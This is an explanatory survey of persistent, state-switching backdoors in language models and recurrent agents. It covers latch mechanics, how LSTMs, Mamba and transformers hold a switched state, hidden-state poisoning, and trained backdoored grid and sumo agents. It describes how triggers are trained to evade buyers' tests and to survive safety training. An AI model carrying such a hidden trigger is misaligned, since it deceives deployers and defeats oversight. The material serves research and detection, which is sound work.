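# Persistent state-switching backdoors in language models: construction, persistence and detection

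## What a state-switching backdoor is

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that someone has trained into it and that appears only under a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and what the model does after the trigger is called the triggered behaviour. The model performs normally on other inputs, so a buyer who tests it on everyday tasks will probably see nothing odd. Some researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

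In a state-switching backdoor, a short input called the trigger turns on a behaviour that continues after the input has passed. For a harmless example, suppose a chat model answers English questions in English, but its builder has trained it so that a certain Latin phrase, typed once, makes it answer in French for the rest of the conversation. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined a similar model, in which a Latin trigger switches English output to French, but they measured the switch directly after the trigger and not over later messages.

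Most backdoors have no such lasting effect. Backdoor poisoning means planting a backdoor by tampering with training data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers, as the first case. The attackers added a small patch to some training images and relabeled those images as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. In one demonstration, a sticker on a stop sign made the classifier label it as a speed limit sign. Without the sticker, the classifier would label the next picture of the sign correctly.

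Yang, Iyer and colleagues described persistent backdoors for recurrent agents in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models* (2019). These agents are programs that choose actions step by step while carrying an internal memory. Work on language models came later. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which the trigger consists of small strings scattered over a conversation.

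### The latch

What the stop-sign classifier lacks is memory, and one bit of it would do. A latch is a one-bit state that a trigger sets and that keeps its value until something resets it. The input that sets it is the on-trigger, and the input that resets it is the off-trigger. Write xₜ for the new input at step t and sₜ for the state after the model has read it, with s₀ = 0 when the conversation starts. Then:

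- sₜ = 1 if xₜ contains an on-trigger
- sₜ = 0 if xₜ contains an off-trigger
- sₜ = sₜ₋₁ in every other case

The output depends on both the state and the input, yₜ = g(sₜ, xₜ). In the example, the state determines the language and the input supplies the question. An ordinary backdoor has the form yₜ = g(bₜ, xₜ), where bₜ is 1 if xₜ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The only formal difference is that bₜ, unlike sₜ, does not depend on step t − 1. The table shows both kinds of backdoor over six messages, with a second Latin phrase as the off-trigger.

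| Step | New message | Latch | Reply, state-switching | Reply, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plain question | 0 | English | English |
| 2 | question with on-trigger | 1 | French | French |
| 3 | plain question | 1 | French | English |
| 4 | plain question | 1 | French | English |
| 5 | question with off-trigger | 0 | English | English |
| 6 | plain question | 0 | English | English |

Computer scientists call the same object a flip-flop. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a machine with two states and three input symbols, which amount to "write 0", "write 1" and "do nothing". In the paper's plain-English version, Alice turns a light on or off, Bob eats a banana or an apple, and after many such sentences the model has to complete a statement about whether the light is on. The sentences about Bob leave the state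 unchanged, as the plain questions in the table do.

Liu and colleagues point out two algebraic properties of this machine that matter when testing for a switch. First, the order of writes affects the final state, so on followed by off leaves a different state from off followed by on. Second, each write erases the previous state, so state 1 doesn't show when the on-trigger came or how often. A tester who sends the on-trigger twice in a row in one conversation therefore learns nothing from the second attempt. The latch has to return to 0 first, through an off-trigger or a new conversation.

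Under the definition above, a message containing both triggers would switch the backdoor both on and off. If the input is read token by token, the later trigger determines the state. A builder who works with whole messages has to choose a rule for this case and train the model to follow it. Many designs have no off-trigger. Yang and colleagues treat it as an optional second trigger, also trained, that returns the agent to its normal behaviour.

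A backdoor can also have more than two states. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (Dai, Tang et al., 2026) describes its backdoors as Mealy machines, in which the current state and input together determine the next state and the output. The latch is a two-state Mealy machine. One program in the paper keeps three bits, one for each condition it has to observe, and acts when all three are 1. Each bit is a latch without an off-trigger.

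Because the output also depends on the input, the state can be 1 without any visible effect. For example, if a user asks for a French translation, the reply is French in either state. Yang and colleagues compare this to an incubation period, because an agent may observe the trigger now and behave differently only when a critical decision comes up much later. So a normal-looking reply right after a suspected trigger does not prove that the latch is still at 0. A latch can also make errors, either by turning on without its trigger (a false activation) or by turning off without an off-trigger (a lapse).

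Some backdoors look like latches but don't store any state. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes one that activates on chosen turn numbers, whatever the user writes. If it activated on every turn from the fifth onwards, the transcript would look the same as that of a latch whose on-trigger came in message five, even though nothing in the text had switched it on. Moving the supposed trigger to message two or message nine would distinguish the two, because only the latch's activation would move with it.

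### Three meanings of "persistent"

Researchers call backdoors persistent for at least three different reasons, and a claim about one is easy to read as a claim about another.

For a latch, persistence means how long the triggered behaviour lasts over later context after a single trigger, measured in tokens, messages or steps in a game. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which closes a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes a small maze that isolates this property. The trigger is a pattern of colours on the walls, which is out of sight by the time the agent reaches the end of the corridor and has to turn left or right. The agent can choose correctly only if it has kept one bit of information from when the pattern was visible.

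In other work, "persistent" means that the effect carries over from one session to the next, where a session is a conversation that starts with an empty context. The latch defined above can't do this, because its value disappears with the context. Dai and colleagues use a memory store outside the model instead. Their agent writes its current state to the store, and the surrounding software puts the store's contents into the prompt of every new session, where the model reads the state as text.

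A backdoor can also persist in a different sense, by remaining in the weights (the model's learned numbers) after someone trains the model further. "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, uses "persist" in this sense in its subtitle, and Kulumba and colleagues cite it for the finding that standard safety training failed to remove planted behaviours. NIST lists "latent" backdoors, which are designed to survive fine-tuning of a network's last few layers on clean data. But NIST also reports that in federated learning, where many participants send updates to a shared model, most backdoors fade once the participants who planted them stop contributing regularly.

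A backdoor can have either of these properties without the other because the rule for switching state is stored in the weights, while the current state exists only during a run. Closing the conversation erases the state but leaves the rule intact. Fine-tuning might erase the rule from a model that, once triggered, would have kept responding in French for hundreds of messages. A backdoor that survives safety training may still need its trigger in every message, so Hubinger's result is not evidence about persistence over later context.

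### Who trains the model and who runs it

Backdoors are a practical concern because people often use models trained by strangers. Yang and colleagues describe a user who wants an agent for some task and an adversary who builds it. The adversary trains two policies into one network, the one the user expects and a hidden one, then offers the model in a sharing marketplace or delivers it as a training contractor. The user tests the model on normal cases, finds that it works and deploys it. Reese and colleagues focus on the buyer, who has to validate a model developed by an outside party, often without seeing the training data. In the scenario Dai and colleagues study, the attacker fine-tunes a model and publishes it, and the victim downloads it and runs it locally. After that, the attacker can only insert a single trigger.

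The trainer knows the trigger, chose the data and has tried out both behaviours, but normally cannot see the deployment. In the threat model of *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), the attacker checks how often the trigger works and how well the model still does its ordinary tasks, since few people would adopt a model that had become worse. Someone who downloads and deploys the model can inspect every weight and log every input, output and internal activation, but doesn't have the training examples or know whether there is a trigger to look for. Someone who rents the model through a hosted service sees only the text that goes in and comes out.

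The trigger can come from a third party. Dai and colleagues note that it may be in a user's request or in outside content that a tool returns. An outsider can also plant the backdoor. Reese and colleagues observe that modern training sets are too large for anyone to check every sample, so material planted on the web can put a backdoor into a model that a company trained in-house.

A latch makes it harder for the deployer to trace an unexpected reply to its trigger. Suppose a user complains about a French reply to message thirty. Messages twenty-nine and thirty are both plain English questions. The cause may be in message two, and nobody will find it without a log that goes back to the start of the session. Yang and colleagues similarly point out that a trigger that appears briefly and vanishes is much harder to spot than one that has to stay in view.

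A test model is deliberately given a harmless backdoor by a trainer who is on the defender's side and knows the backdoor. The TrojAI evaluators trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with a trojan, to score detection methods. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses eight backdoors, including switches to French, German and capital letters, each triggered by three random words. Kulumba and colleagues keep the behaviour benign because harmful outputs can degrade a model well beyond the triggered cases, and because a language switch is much easier to measure. For a fair test, the builder still has to withhold the trigger from whoever examines the model, because a real deployer would not have it.

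### How recurrent models and transformers read a text

Both kinds of model receive text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A recurrent model takes them one at a time. It holds a fixed-size list of numbers, the recurrent state, and at each token it computes a new state from the old one and the token it has just received. It then has no further access to the token itself; whatever it will need later has to be in the state. The best-known design is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. For each number in its memory it computes

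new value = f × old value + i × candidate

where the candidate comes from the current input and the previous output, and f and i, the forget gate and the input gate, lie between 0 and 1. With f near 1 and i near 0 the old value stays. With f near 0 and i near 1 the candidate replaces it. That is already most of a latch: the network has to learn to open the input gate at the on-trigger and keep it shut otherwise. Small leaks add up, however. A forget gate of 0.99 leaves only about 37 per cent of a value after a hundred tokens, unless the input gate tops it up along the way.

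A transformer, the design behind most large language models, has no such running summary. It turns every token into a vector and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. The model that Kulumba and colleagues studied has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. In each layer, attention lets each position gather information from earlier positions but not later ones, with weights computed from their contents. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both add their results to the position's existing vector. Only the last position has access to the whole text, so the model uses its final vector to compute a score for every possible next token. The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores some internal vectors of the earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which grows with the text, whereas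 a recurrent state stays the same size.

In a chat, the model receives the entire dialogue so far before each reply, as *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* explains, so the Latin phrase from message two is still in its input at message forty. The definition of the latch therefore requires xₜ to stand for the new message alone. If xₜ stood for the whole context, an ordinary backdoor that checks the whole input for its phrase would count as acting only while its trigger is present, even though it would produce French until the end of the conversation. Such a model needs no stored bit, because it can look up the phrase again each time. An off-trigger makes the lookup harder, since the model must work out which of the two phrases came last. The model's own French replies are also in the context, which may be enough to keep the next one French.

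## Where a sequence model can hold the switched state

If a chat model replies in French at message forty because of a Latin phrase in message two, one bit of information has persisted across the messages in between. The carrier, meaning whatever holds that bit, can be a recurrent state, attention to earlier tokens, or the model's own replies. The type of carrier affects how long the switch lasts and what ends it, and one model may well use several at once.

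### The LSTM cell

In an LSTM the carrier is a list of stored values called the cell. For each value c, the network computes at every token

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

The first line is the update already given, with g as the candidate. The second adds an output gate o, also between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the value passes to the rest of the network as the output h.

Suppose the trigger writes c₀ and the input gate then stays shut. After T more tokens the cell holds

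c_T = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_T × c₀

so the stored value decays as the product of the forget gates. The 37 per cent that a constant gate of 0.99 leaves after 100 tokens is also what a gate of 0.999 leaves after 1,000. In general, a gate of 1 − 1/n leaves about 37 per cent after n tokens. To keep 90 per cent over 10,000 tokens, the gate has to stay at about 0.99999.

Shrinkage alone doesn't destroy a bit, because the network needs only the value's sign. But when later tokens add small amounts to the same cell, what remains of the trigger's contribution must outweigh their sum for the bit to survive.

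An LSTM can also learn to replenish the stored value. Its gates and candidate depend on hₜ₋₁, which depends on that value, so the network can add a small amount of the same sign at each step. With f = 0.99, i = 0.01 and a candidate of +1 whenever c is positive, a value of 1 stays at 1, and a value of 0.5 rises gradually toward 1. With a candidate of −1 whenever c is negative, the cell has a second resting value at −1.

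*Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) describes the one-bit memory task as holding a constant output and flipping it only on a brief input pulse, which requires two stable fixed points separated by a nonlinear boundary. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged, and it is stable if nearby states move back towards it. For example, the one-number network vₜ = tanh(2vₜ₋₁ + uₜ), where u is the input, settles at about +0.96 or −0.96 when there is no input. An input of −0.5 moves it from 0.96 to 0.89, and it returns to 0.96 once the input ends. An input of −3 moves it to −0.80, and it then settles at −0.96. Ordinary text would have to act like the small input and the off-trigger like the large one. A network that has learned two such stable states can hold its bit far longer than the product of its forget gates suggests.

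### State space models

State space models such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size state, with a simpler update:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

In this equation xₜ is the internal vector of one token, not a whole message. Aₜ sets how much of the old state survives, and Bₜ sets how strongly the token writes to it. In Mamba, both depend on the token. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) gives the decay as Aₜ = exp(ΔₜA), where A is a negative number fixed after training and Δₜ is a positive step size that the layer computes from the token. If A = −1, a token with Δ = 0.001 keeps 99.9 per cent of the old value, and a token with Δ = 5 keeps 0.7 per cent. The write strength also grows with Δ, so a token with a large step replaces the old value. A latch therefore needs a large Δ at the on-trigger and the off-trigger and a tiny one everywhere else. Even tiny steps add up, so a thousand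 tokens with Δ = 0.001 leave e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, of the value.

A Mamba layer can hold a bit, but it can't refresh it the way an LSTM can, because its Aₜ and Bₜ depend on the vector from the layer below and not on the layer's own previous state. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) proved in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* that two layers of a general state space model can track a flip-flop at any text length, even with limited numerical precision. Their flip-flop text alternates instructions and bits. The first layer stores the latest instruction, so the second layer has both the instruction and the bit that follows it. If the instruction is "write", the second layer sets its decay factor to 0 and stores the new bit. Otherwise, it sets the factor to 1 and adds nothing.

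The same work shows that if the decay factors can't be negative, as in Mamba, no such model can tell whether a text of arbitrary length contains an even or an odd number of ones. LSTMs don't have this limit. A backdoor that used the same phrase to turn French on and off would run into this problem, because the model would have to track whether the phrase had appeared an even or an odd number of times. Separate on- and off-triggers avoid it, because then only the latest trigger counts.

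Capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle, since recording whether the model has switched takes only one bit. *GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) reports that the recurrent state of a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model takes up about 100 megabytes. Removing half of the state dimensions raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about one point.

Getting the right bit into the state is harder, as Yarden and colleagues found with two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a name, followed by a long phone book, and asked for that person's number. The models often failed, although they had the name from the start and could have ignored every other entry. Marking the right entry with the word "target" more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books. They then copied the step sizes of only the ten digit tokens from the marked run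 into the unmarked one, and accuracy rose nearly to the marked level. Accuracy came close to perfect when they scaled those step sizes up and fell close to zero when they scaled them down.

Timing was part of the cause. A probe (a simple classifier that reads one property from internal activations) could identify the right entry after one or two layers in the marked text, but only after nearly ten in the unmarked text. By then, some of the layers that should have stored the number had already processed it. This suggests that a distinctive phrase is a better trigger for a latch than one whose meaning depends on something said much earlier.

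### Looking the trigger up again

A transformer doesn't need to store the switched state, because each new token can attend to the trigger itself. How well this works depends on the trigger's share of attention.

Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head gives every available position a score, raises e to the power of each score, and divides by the total so that the weights sum to 1. Suppose the trigger occupies one position and scores m above n − 1 competitors that all have the same score. Its weight is then

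e^m / (e^m + n − 1)

For m = 10, e^m is about 22,026. The table gives the trigger's weight for this margin and for a larger one.

| Positions in context (n) | Weight at m = 10 | Weight at m = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 69% | nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 77% |

If a text becomes 100 times longer, the margin needs to grow by only about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, to give the same weight. But Liu and colleagues show that if the vectors have length at most 1, and the head's weights can stretch a vector by at most a factor σ, all scores lie between −σ and σ. The margin therefore cannot exceed 2σ, and a head with fixed weights must spread its attention more thinly as the text grows.

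An attention weight of 18 per cent can still be enough. The head sums the contributions from all positions, so if the other positions contribute nothing along the direction that signals "trigger present", the signal is weaker but nothing interferes with it, and later normalisation can scale it back up. Liu and colleagues make this argument for the filler tokens in their task. It works less well when the context contains many other triggers. An off-trigger does interfere with the signal, so the head also needs reliable information about order.

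Lookup also requires the trigger phrase to still be in the context. If the chat software drops the oldest messages to save space, the phrase can be lost with them. A recurrent model that has already read the phrase can still keep the bit that records the switch.

### Flip-flop language modelling

Liu and colleagues turned the flip-flop into a test for language models. Each string alternates instructions and bits, for example "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0", where w means write, i means ignore and r means read. The bit after an r must equal the bit after the most recent w. In terms of the latch, "w 1" is the on-trigger, "w 0" is the off-trigger, the ignore pairs are ordinary text, and only a read reveals the state.

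They first proved that a transformer with two layers and one head per layer can do this. The first layer marks each w and the bit that follows it. In the second layer, a position j in a text of length T gets the score

c × (mark + j/T)

where the mark is 1 or 0 and c is a constant. Marked positions beat unmarked ones, and among the marked positions the latest wins, which is the bit after the last w. The head copies that bit. The weakness is the small gap between neighbours, which is only c/T. For the latest position to take nearly all the attention, c has to grow roughly in proportion to T log T, so a longer text needs larger weights.

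Liu and colleagues' training results were less clean than the proof. The training strings had 512 tokens, and 80 per cent of their instructions were "ignore". The models were tested on sparse strings, with 98 per cent ignores and so long gaps between writes, and on dense strings, with 10 per cent ignores. The standard transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters. It made no errors on new strings like those in training, except in a few runs that had not trained properly. On the sparse and dense strings it made occasional errors, at rates that varied widely between training runs and even within a single run. A one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters, trained for a twentieth as many steps, made no errors at all in any of 100 runs.

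Distance can't fully explain the errors, because the transformers also failed on dense strings, where the last write is usually close by but there are more writes to confuse with one another. The way a model handles position can also cause errors. Liu and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer model behaves correctly at every length only if one product of its position weights is exactly zero, which training is unlikely to achieve. They also observed the effect in a trained one-layer model. When one or two writes came before 800 filler tokens, early positions attended to the right write, but attention at late positions shifted to recent filler. In a switched chat model, this kind of shift would appear as a lapse.

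The researchers trained 10,625 transformers while looking for a way to eliminate the errors. Larger models, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and penalties for diffuse attention all helped to varying degrees, but none reliably removed the errors. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked best by a wide margin, with no detected error in 6 of 25 runs. Someone building a test model on a transformer should probably train it on both very long gaps and frequent switching.

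Later work has mostly confirmed the advantage of recurrence. Sarrof and colleagues trained a small one-layer Mamba on the same data, and after about 1,400 steps it made no errors on either test set, one of which had longer gaps. Zhou (2026), in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, trained very small Mamba-2 models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of 51 to 100. Accuracy was 96.25 per cent with one layer and 99.05 per cent with two, so even a recurrent model can make errors on strings longer than those it was trained on.

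Zhou also added an "undo" instruction that restores the value before the last write. The two-layer model scored 98.55 per cent at training lengths, but only 41.10 per cent on strings with ten undos in a row, which is worse than guessing. It had often learned to flip the current bit instead, which gives the right answer after "off, on, undo" but the wrong one after "on, on, undo", where the state should stay on. An off-trigger that means "English from now on" is therefore a more reliable design than one that means "go back to what you were doing before".

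Repeating a transformer's layers does not substitute for a state carried from one token to the next. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) compared plain transformers with two variants that apply their layers repeatedly, and the plain ones were more accurate on flip-flop strings. The variants may not have learned when to stop repeating.

Changing attention itself has worked better. *PaTH Attention* (2025) connects the flip-flop errors with rotary position embedding, the usual way of encoding word order in current language models. It adjusts the match between two tokens according to the distance between them, whatever the text in between contains. A write that came later therefore has no direct way to cancel an earlier one. The Forgetting Transformer adds such a way by giving every token a forget gate between 0 and 1. The weight of position j, seen from position i,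 becomes proportional to

fⱼ₊₁ × fⱼ₊₂ × … × fᵢ × e^score

This applies the LSTM's product of forget gates to attention. If each write has a gate of 0.001, it cuts the weight of everything before it a thousandfold, so the latest write easily outweighs the earlier ones. *First Passage Attention* (Yuxuan Liu, 2026) goes further by letting a later token cancel recent positions without cancelling older ones. Small models with this design learned the flip-flop task in every training run.

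The same paper reports a test of retrieving a number planted in a long text, a task that resembles looking up a trigger. The models had 110 million parameters and were trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. On prompts of roughly 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, the standard transformer never found the number, the one with forget gates found it 20 per cent of the time, and the model with the new design found it every time. A switch that works by lookup may therefore fail once a conversation is longer than the training texts, although each design was trained only once and large commercial models train on much longer texts.

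### Overwriting the recurrent state with text

A recurrent model can't reread the trigger, so if later text overwrites the bit that records the switch, that bit is lost. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, studied how little text is needed to overwrite the state. They argue from the update equation that if every token in a short string multiplies the old state by at most ρ, then L such tokens leave at most ρ^L of it. With ρ = 0.3, six tokens would leave less than 0.1% of the old state. If the last token also writes strongly, the state mostly reflects the string rather than the document before it.

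They confirmed this in the first layer of Mamba by searching for six-token strings that erase what earlier text left in the state. With the best string, the state after the document and the string had a cosine similarity of 0.997 (1 means the same direction) with the state after the string alone, so the document had left almost no trace in that layer.

To find out whether whole models forget, they built a reading test from 120 research abstracts. The model read one abstract, a short disruptive text and six unrelated abstracts, in that order, then answered true-or-false questions about the first abstract. A score of 0 is what guessing would earn, and 1 is a perfect score. The table shows the scores without the disruptive text and the range of scores across seven plain-language versions of it.

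| Model | Type | Undisturbed | With disruptive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | state space | 0.242 | 0.017–0.200 |
| Pythia-2.8b | transformer | 0.033 | 0.004–0.138 |
| SmolLM3-3B | transformer | 1.000 | 0.983–1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | hybrid, mostly Mamba layers | 1.000 | 0.992–1.000 |

Mamba's score fell by 62 per cent on average, and five of the seven texts had a statistically significant effect. Obedience to an instruction to forget does not fully explain the drop. A text stating that the earlier content would be deleted lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, but a version stating that the content would be kept still lowered it by 5.4 points.

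The comparison with transformers is weaker than it looks. Pythia matches Mamba in size and training data, but its score was already close to chance, so it could not fall much. SmolLM3's score could have fallen a long way and didn't, but SmolLM3 has had instruction training, which Mamba-2.8b has not. Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no instruction-trained Mamba of similar size to compare it with, and they base their argument on the mechanism.

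The evidence on hybrids is weaker still. The paper's abstract reports that Jamba "collapses" under some triggers, but in the reading test this happened only with a string containing the end-of-text token. The same string also reduced the score of Pythia, a pure transformer, to zero, so recurrence can't be the whole cause. The paper gives more weight to a second test, which measured how often a model obeyed instructions hidden in the input. A combination of disruptive phrases raised Jamba's rate from 0.49 to 0.74 and lowered that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama transformer from 0.27 to 0.17. But one of those phrases, a fake end to the model's answer, multiplied both models' rates by about 1.46 when used alone, so its effect doesn't appear to be specific to recurrence.

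These experiments used ordinary public models without trained backdoors, and the result was lost information rather than a chosen new behaviour. The Mamba results do show, however, that a short text can overwrite much of what a recurrent model has stored in its state. A latch held there could therefore lapse after a passage unrelated to its off-trigger. In a hybrid model, the attention layers might find the original trigger again and restore the behaviour.

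### The model's own output

Most text stays in one language from one sentence to the next, so a model's own French replies make more French likely. The Latin trigger phrase may only have to make the first few words of one reply French. Those words make the rest of the reply likely to be French, which makes the next reply likely to be French too. The replies then hold the switched state, so French could continue even if someone deleted the trigger phrase.

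A simple model shows how long this might last. It assumes that a reply following a French one is also in French with probability p, regardless of the rest of the context. A run of French then survives k more replies with probability p^k. For p = 0.99, that is 37 per cent after 100 replies, the same arithmetic as for the forget gate. In a real conversation, p would probably rise as French replies accumulate, while the user's English questions would lower it.

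This loop gives a transformer something close to a recurrent state. Within a single pass, information can move from an earlier position to a later one only by going up a layer, so a model with 32 layers can pass a bit along at most 32 times. Each token the model writes re-enters at the bottom layer, so the chain can continue for as long as the conversation does. Liu and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which the model regularly writes a reminder of the current state into its text so that it never has to look far back. They note that a recurrent network uses the same solution.

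Their evidence for the accidental version is indirect. They cite Zhang and colleagues' 2023 work on snowballing hallucinations for the finding that transformers may over-commit to their own earlier errors. In a language switch, the trigger and the French already in the context would both make more French likely, and separating their effects would require changing one while keeping the other fixed.

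A bit held in this way is visible in the transcript, and other people can set it by accident. A user who asks for one answer in French without typing the trigger may get the next in French too, which would be a false activation. A request for one answer in English could likewise end a triggered run. If the surrounding software inserts saved replies into a new session, the French can continue there.

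## Training a recurrent agent to switch and stay switched

An LSTM can implement a latch, but it learns one only if the training task makes the latch useful. Yang and colleagues at General Electric's research laboratory built such a task in 2019. Their agent walks across a grid instead of writing text, so the switched behaviour is easy to score by which of two corners the agent ends up in.

### A grid with two destinations

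The agent starts on the bottom row of a square grid. Its user wants it to reach the top right corner, and the hidden destination is the top left corner. There are holes at random places in between. The agent sees only the three-by-three block of squares around it, so even without the backdoor it needs an LSTM to remember where it has been. The backdoor also uses the LSTM's memory.

The trigger is an orange patch that appears in the agent's view for a single time step. In one demonstration, the agent crossed the same grid twice. Without the patch, it went to the user's corner. When the patch appeared at step 12, the agent turned towards the other corner and kept going after the patch disappeared.

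The agent learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions while an algorithm adjusted its weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Throughout a normal episode, the environment rewarded the agent for reaching the user's corner. In a triggered episode, the environment showed the patch at a random time step and from then on rewarded the agent for reaching the hidden corner instead. The agent received 1 for reaching the correct corner, −1 for falling into a hole or reaching the wrong corner, and 0 at every other step.

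The environment contains a latch, a single bit that records whether the patch has appeared. The environment uses this bit to compute the reward, but the agent never observes it. The patch lasts one step and the reward may come dozens of steps later, so the agent can earn the reward reliably only by keeping its own copy of the bit.

Two policies are hard to fit into one network, because training on one tends to erase the other. Yang and colleagues dealt with this by adjusting the mix of episodes as training went on:

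probability of a normal episode = 0.5 + (Sₜ − Sₙ)

Sₙ and Sₜ are the agent's latest scores on normal and triggered episodes. An agent that succeeds in 90 per cent of normal episodes and 60 per cent of triggered ones gets a normal episode with probability 0.2 and a triggered one with probability 0.8. If the two scores differ by 0.5 or more, the agent trains only on the task it is worse at.

Training started on small grids, such as five by five with no holes, and moved on to harder ones. Backdoored agents took longer to train than clean ones but ended up performing about as well. Most of the network designs the researchers tried learned the backdoor. None of these experiments included an off-trigger.

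### Where the grid agent failed

The researchers compared one clean agent and one backdoored agent more closely. Each had a two-layer LSTM, with 64 units in the first layer and 32 in the second, and had trained on 17×17 grids with 30 holes. On grids of that kind without the trigger, their success rates over 1,000 trials were 94.8 and 93.4 per cent. The paper attributes both figures to the backdoored agent, but the first must be the clean agent's.

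The table gives success rates on some of the other grids. For the triggered runs, success means reaching the hidden corner.

| Grid | Holes | Clean agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 7 | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 11×11 | 11 | 98.1% | 95.4% | 90.6% |
| 11×11 | 22 | 85.6% | 93.9% | 70.1% |
| 19×19 | 19 | 99.5% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
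| 23×23 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 23×23 | 23 | 99.4% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| 23×23 | 46 | 96.4% | 91.4% | 96.5% |
| 27×27 | 27 | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

On the 7×7 grid with seven holes, the backdoored agent navigated well enough without the trigger but reached the hidden corner in only 54.9 per cent of triggered runs. Yang and colleagues suggest that on such a small grid the trigger arrives before the LSTM's cells have settled into their usual range, so the agent doesn't respond to it properly.

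The agent scored 0 per cent on the empty 23×23 grid because of a false activation: it walked to the hidden corner although no patch had appeared. A grid without holes is the same in every trial, so one wrong path is counted a thousand times and the score can only be 0 or 100 per cent.

The problem probably isn't confined to that one grid. On the 27×27 grid with 27 holes, the backdoored agent succeeded in 99.6 per cent of triggered runs but only 79.5 per cent of untriggered ones. It could evidently cross such a grid, so most of the untriggered failures were probably false activations too. This grid had a hole in one square out of 27, compared with about one in ten in the training grids. The switch seems to have become less reliable as the grids grew larger and emptier than those in training, but this reading is tentative because the comparison included only one backdoored agent.

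### The cells that hold the goal

To see how the agent stored its goal, Yang and colleagues ran both agents 350 times with the patch at step 12 and 350 times without it, on 27×27 grids with 90 to 100 holes. They recorded the cell value and the output of each LSTM unit and found three kinds of reaction to the patch:

- Impulse response: the unit reacts strongly for a short time and then returns to its normal range.
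- No response: the unit hardly reacts.
- Step response: the unit leaves its normal range and stays outside it for a long time.

Impulse responses and non-responses occurred in both agents, but only the backdoored agent had step responses. A latch should produce a step response, though the response could also be a side effect, since an agent heading for a different corner sees different things on the way.

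The researchers therefore changed the values of some step-response units by hand while the agent was walking. The agent still avoided the holes but changed its destination. The edits worked in both directions, from the user's corner to the hidden one and back, and other backdoored agents behaved similarly. The edits are better evidence than the curves because they show that these units control the goal. However, the researchers describe the edits only in words and give no success rate. They conjecture that an LSTM keeps this kind of long-term information in very few cells.

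The same cells help explain the errors. On the empty 23×23 grid, their values left the normal range between steps 23 and 30, after a series of ordinary moves. In another run, with the patch, the value dropped suddenly at about step 20 and the agent lapsed, failing to reach the hidden corner. Yang and colleagues suspect the gates, because an input gate that suddenly opens can overwrite the bit and a forget gate that suddenly falls can erase it. Either change would be abrupt, whereas a forget gate that stays just below 1 would make the stored value decay slowly.

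They suggest reducing false activations by training on more varied grids or by using peephole connections, which let the gates read the cell value directly. A large penalty for switching without the trigger should also help, but they expect it to make the agent miss the real trigger more often.

They also propose a monitor that would watch the cells while the agent runs, and alert the user or reset the state if the values moved into an unusual range. They caution that a clean agent may sometimes need a step response too, for example when it gets stuck and has to make a long U-turn, so a step response alone can't prove that an agent has a backdoor. Deployers would also have trouble finding the relevant cells, because the researchers found them by comparing runs with and without a known trigger, which a deployer usually doesn't have. The researchers mention another possible sign of a backdoor,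 which is that backdoored agents seemed to use more cells for storage. This might show in the weights before anyone runs the model.

### Choosing how long the switch lasts

In the grid world, the hidden reward applied until the episode ended. *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) limited it to a set number of steps, L. The agent, also built on a two-layer LSTM, assigned computing jobs to ten virtual machines. The trigger was a pattern across four to six successive inputs. Once the pattern was complete, training replaced each reward r, a number between 0 and 1, with 1 − r for L steps, then restored the normal reward.

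They measured the result with a persistence rate:

1 − |D − L| / L

where D is the number of steps for which the triggered behaviour actually lasted. If L is 7 and the behaviour lasts six steps, the rate is about 0.86, and it is the same if the behaviour lasts eight. With four different triggers, and values of L from 3 to 7, the average rates ranged from 0.93 to 1.0. Performance recovered quickly after the set period. This is a timer more than a latch, because the state resets itself without an off-trigger. Yu and colleagues kept L at ten or below in their main tests because longer memories need larger LSTMs and more training, although they also ran one trigger with L set to 42.

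An earlier project, *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), started from the limits of LSTM memory. It trained agents for simulated two-player contests such as sumo wrestling, and the trigger was the opponent standing still for a while. The team first wrote a program that used a flag to record whether the backdoor had been triggered and to choose between a policy for winning and one for losing. They then trained a two-layer LSTM to imitate the program's moves without receiving the flag as input.

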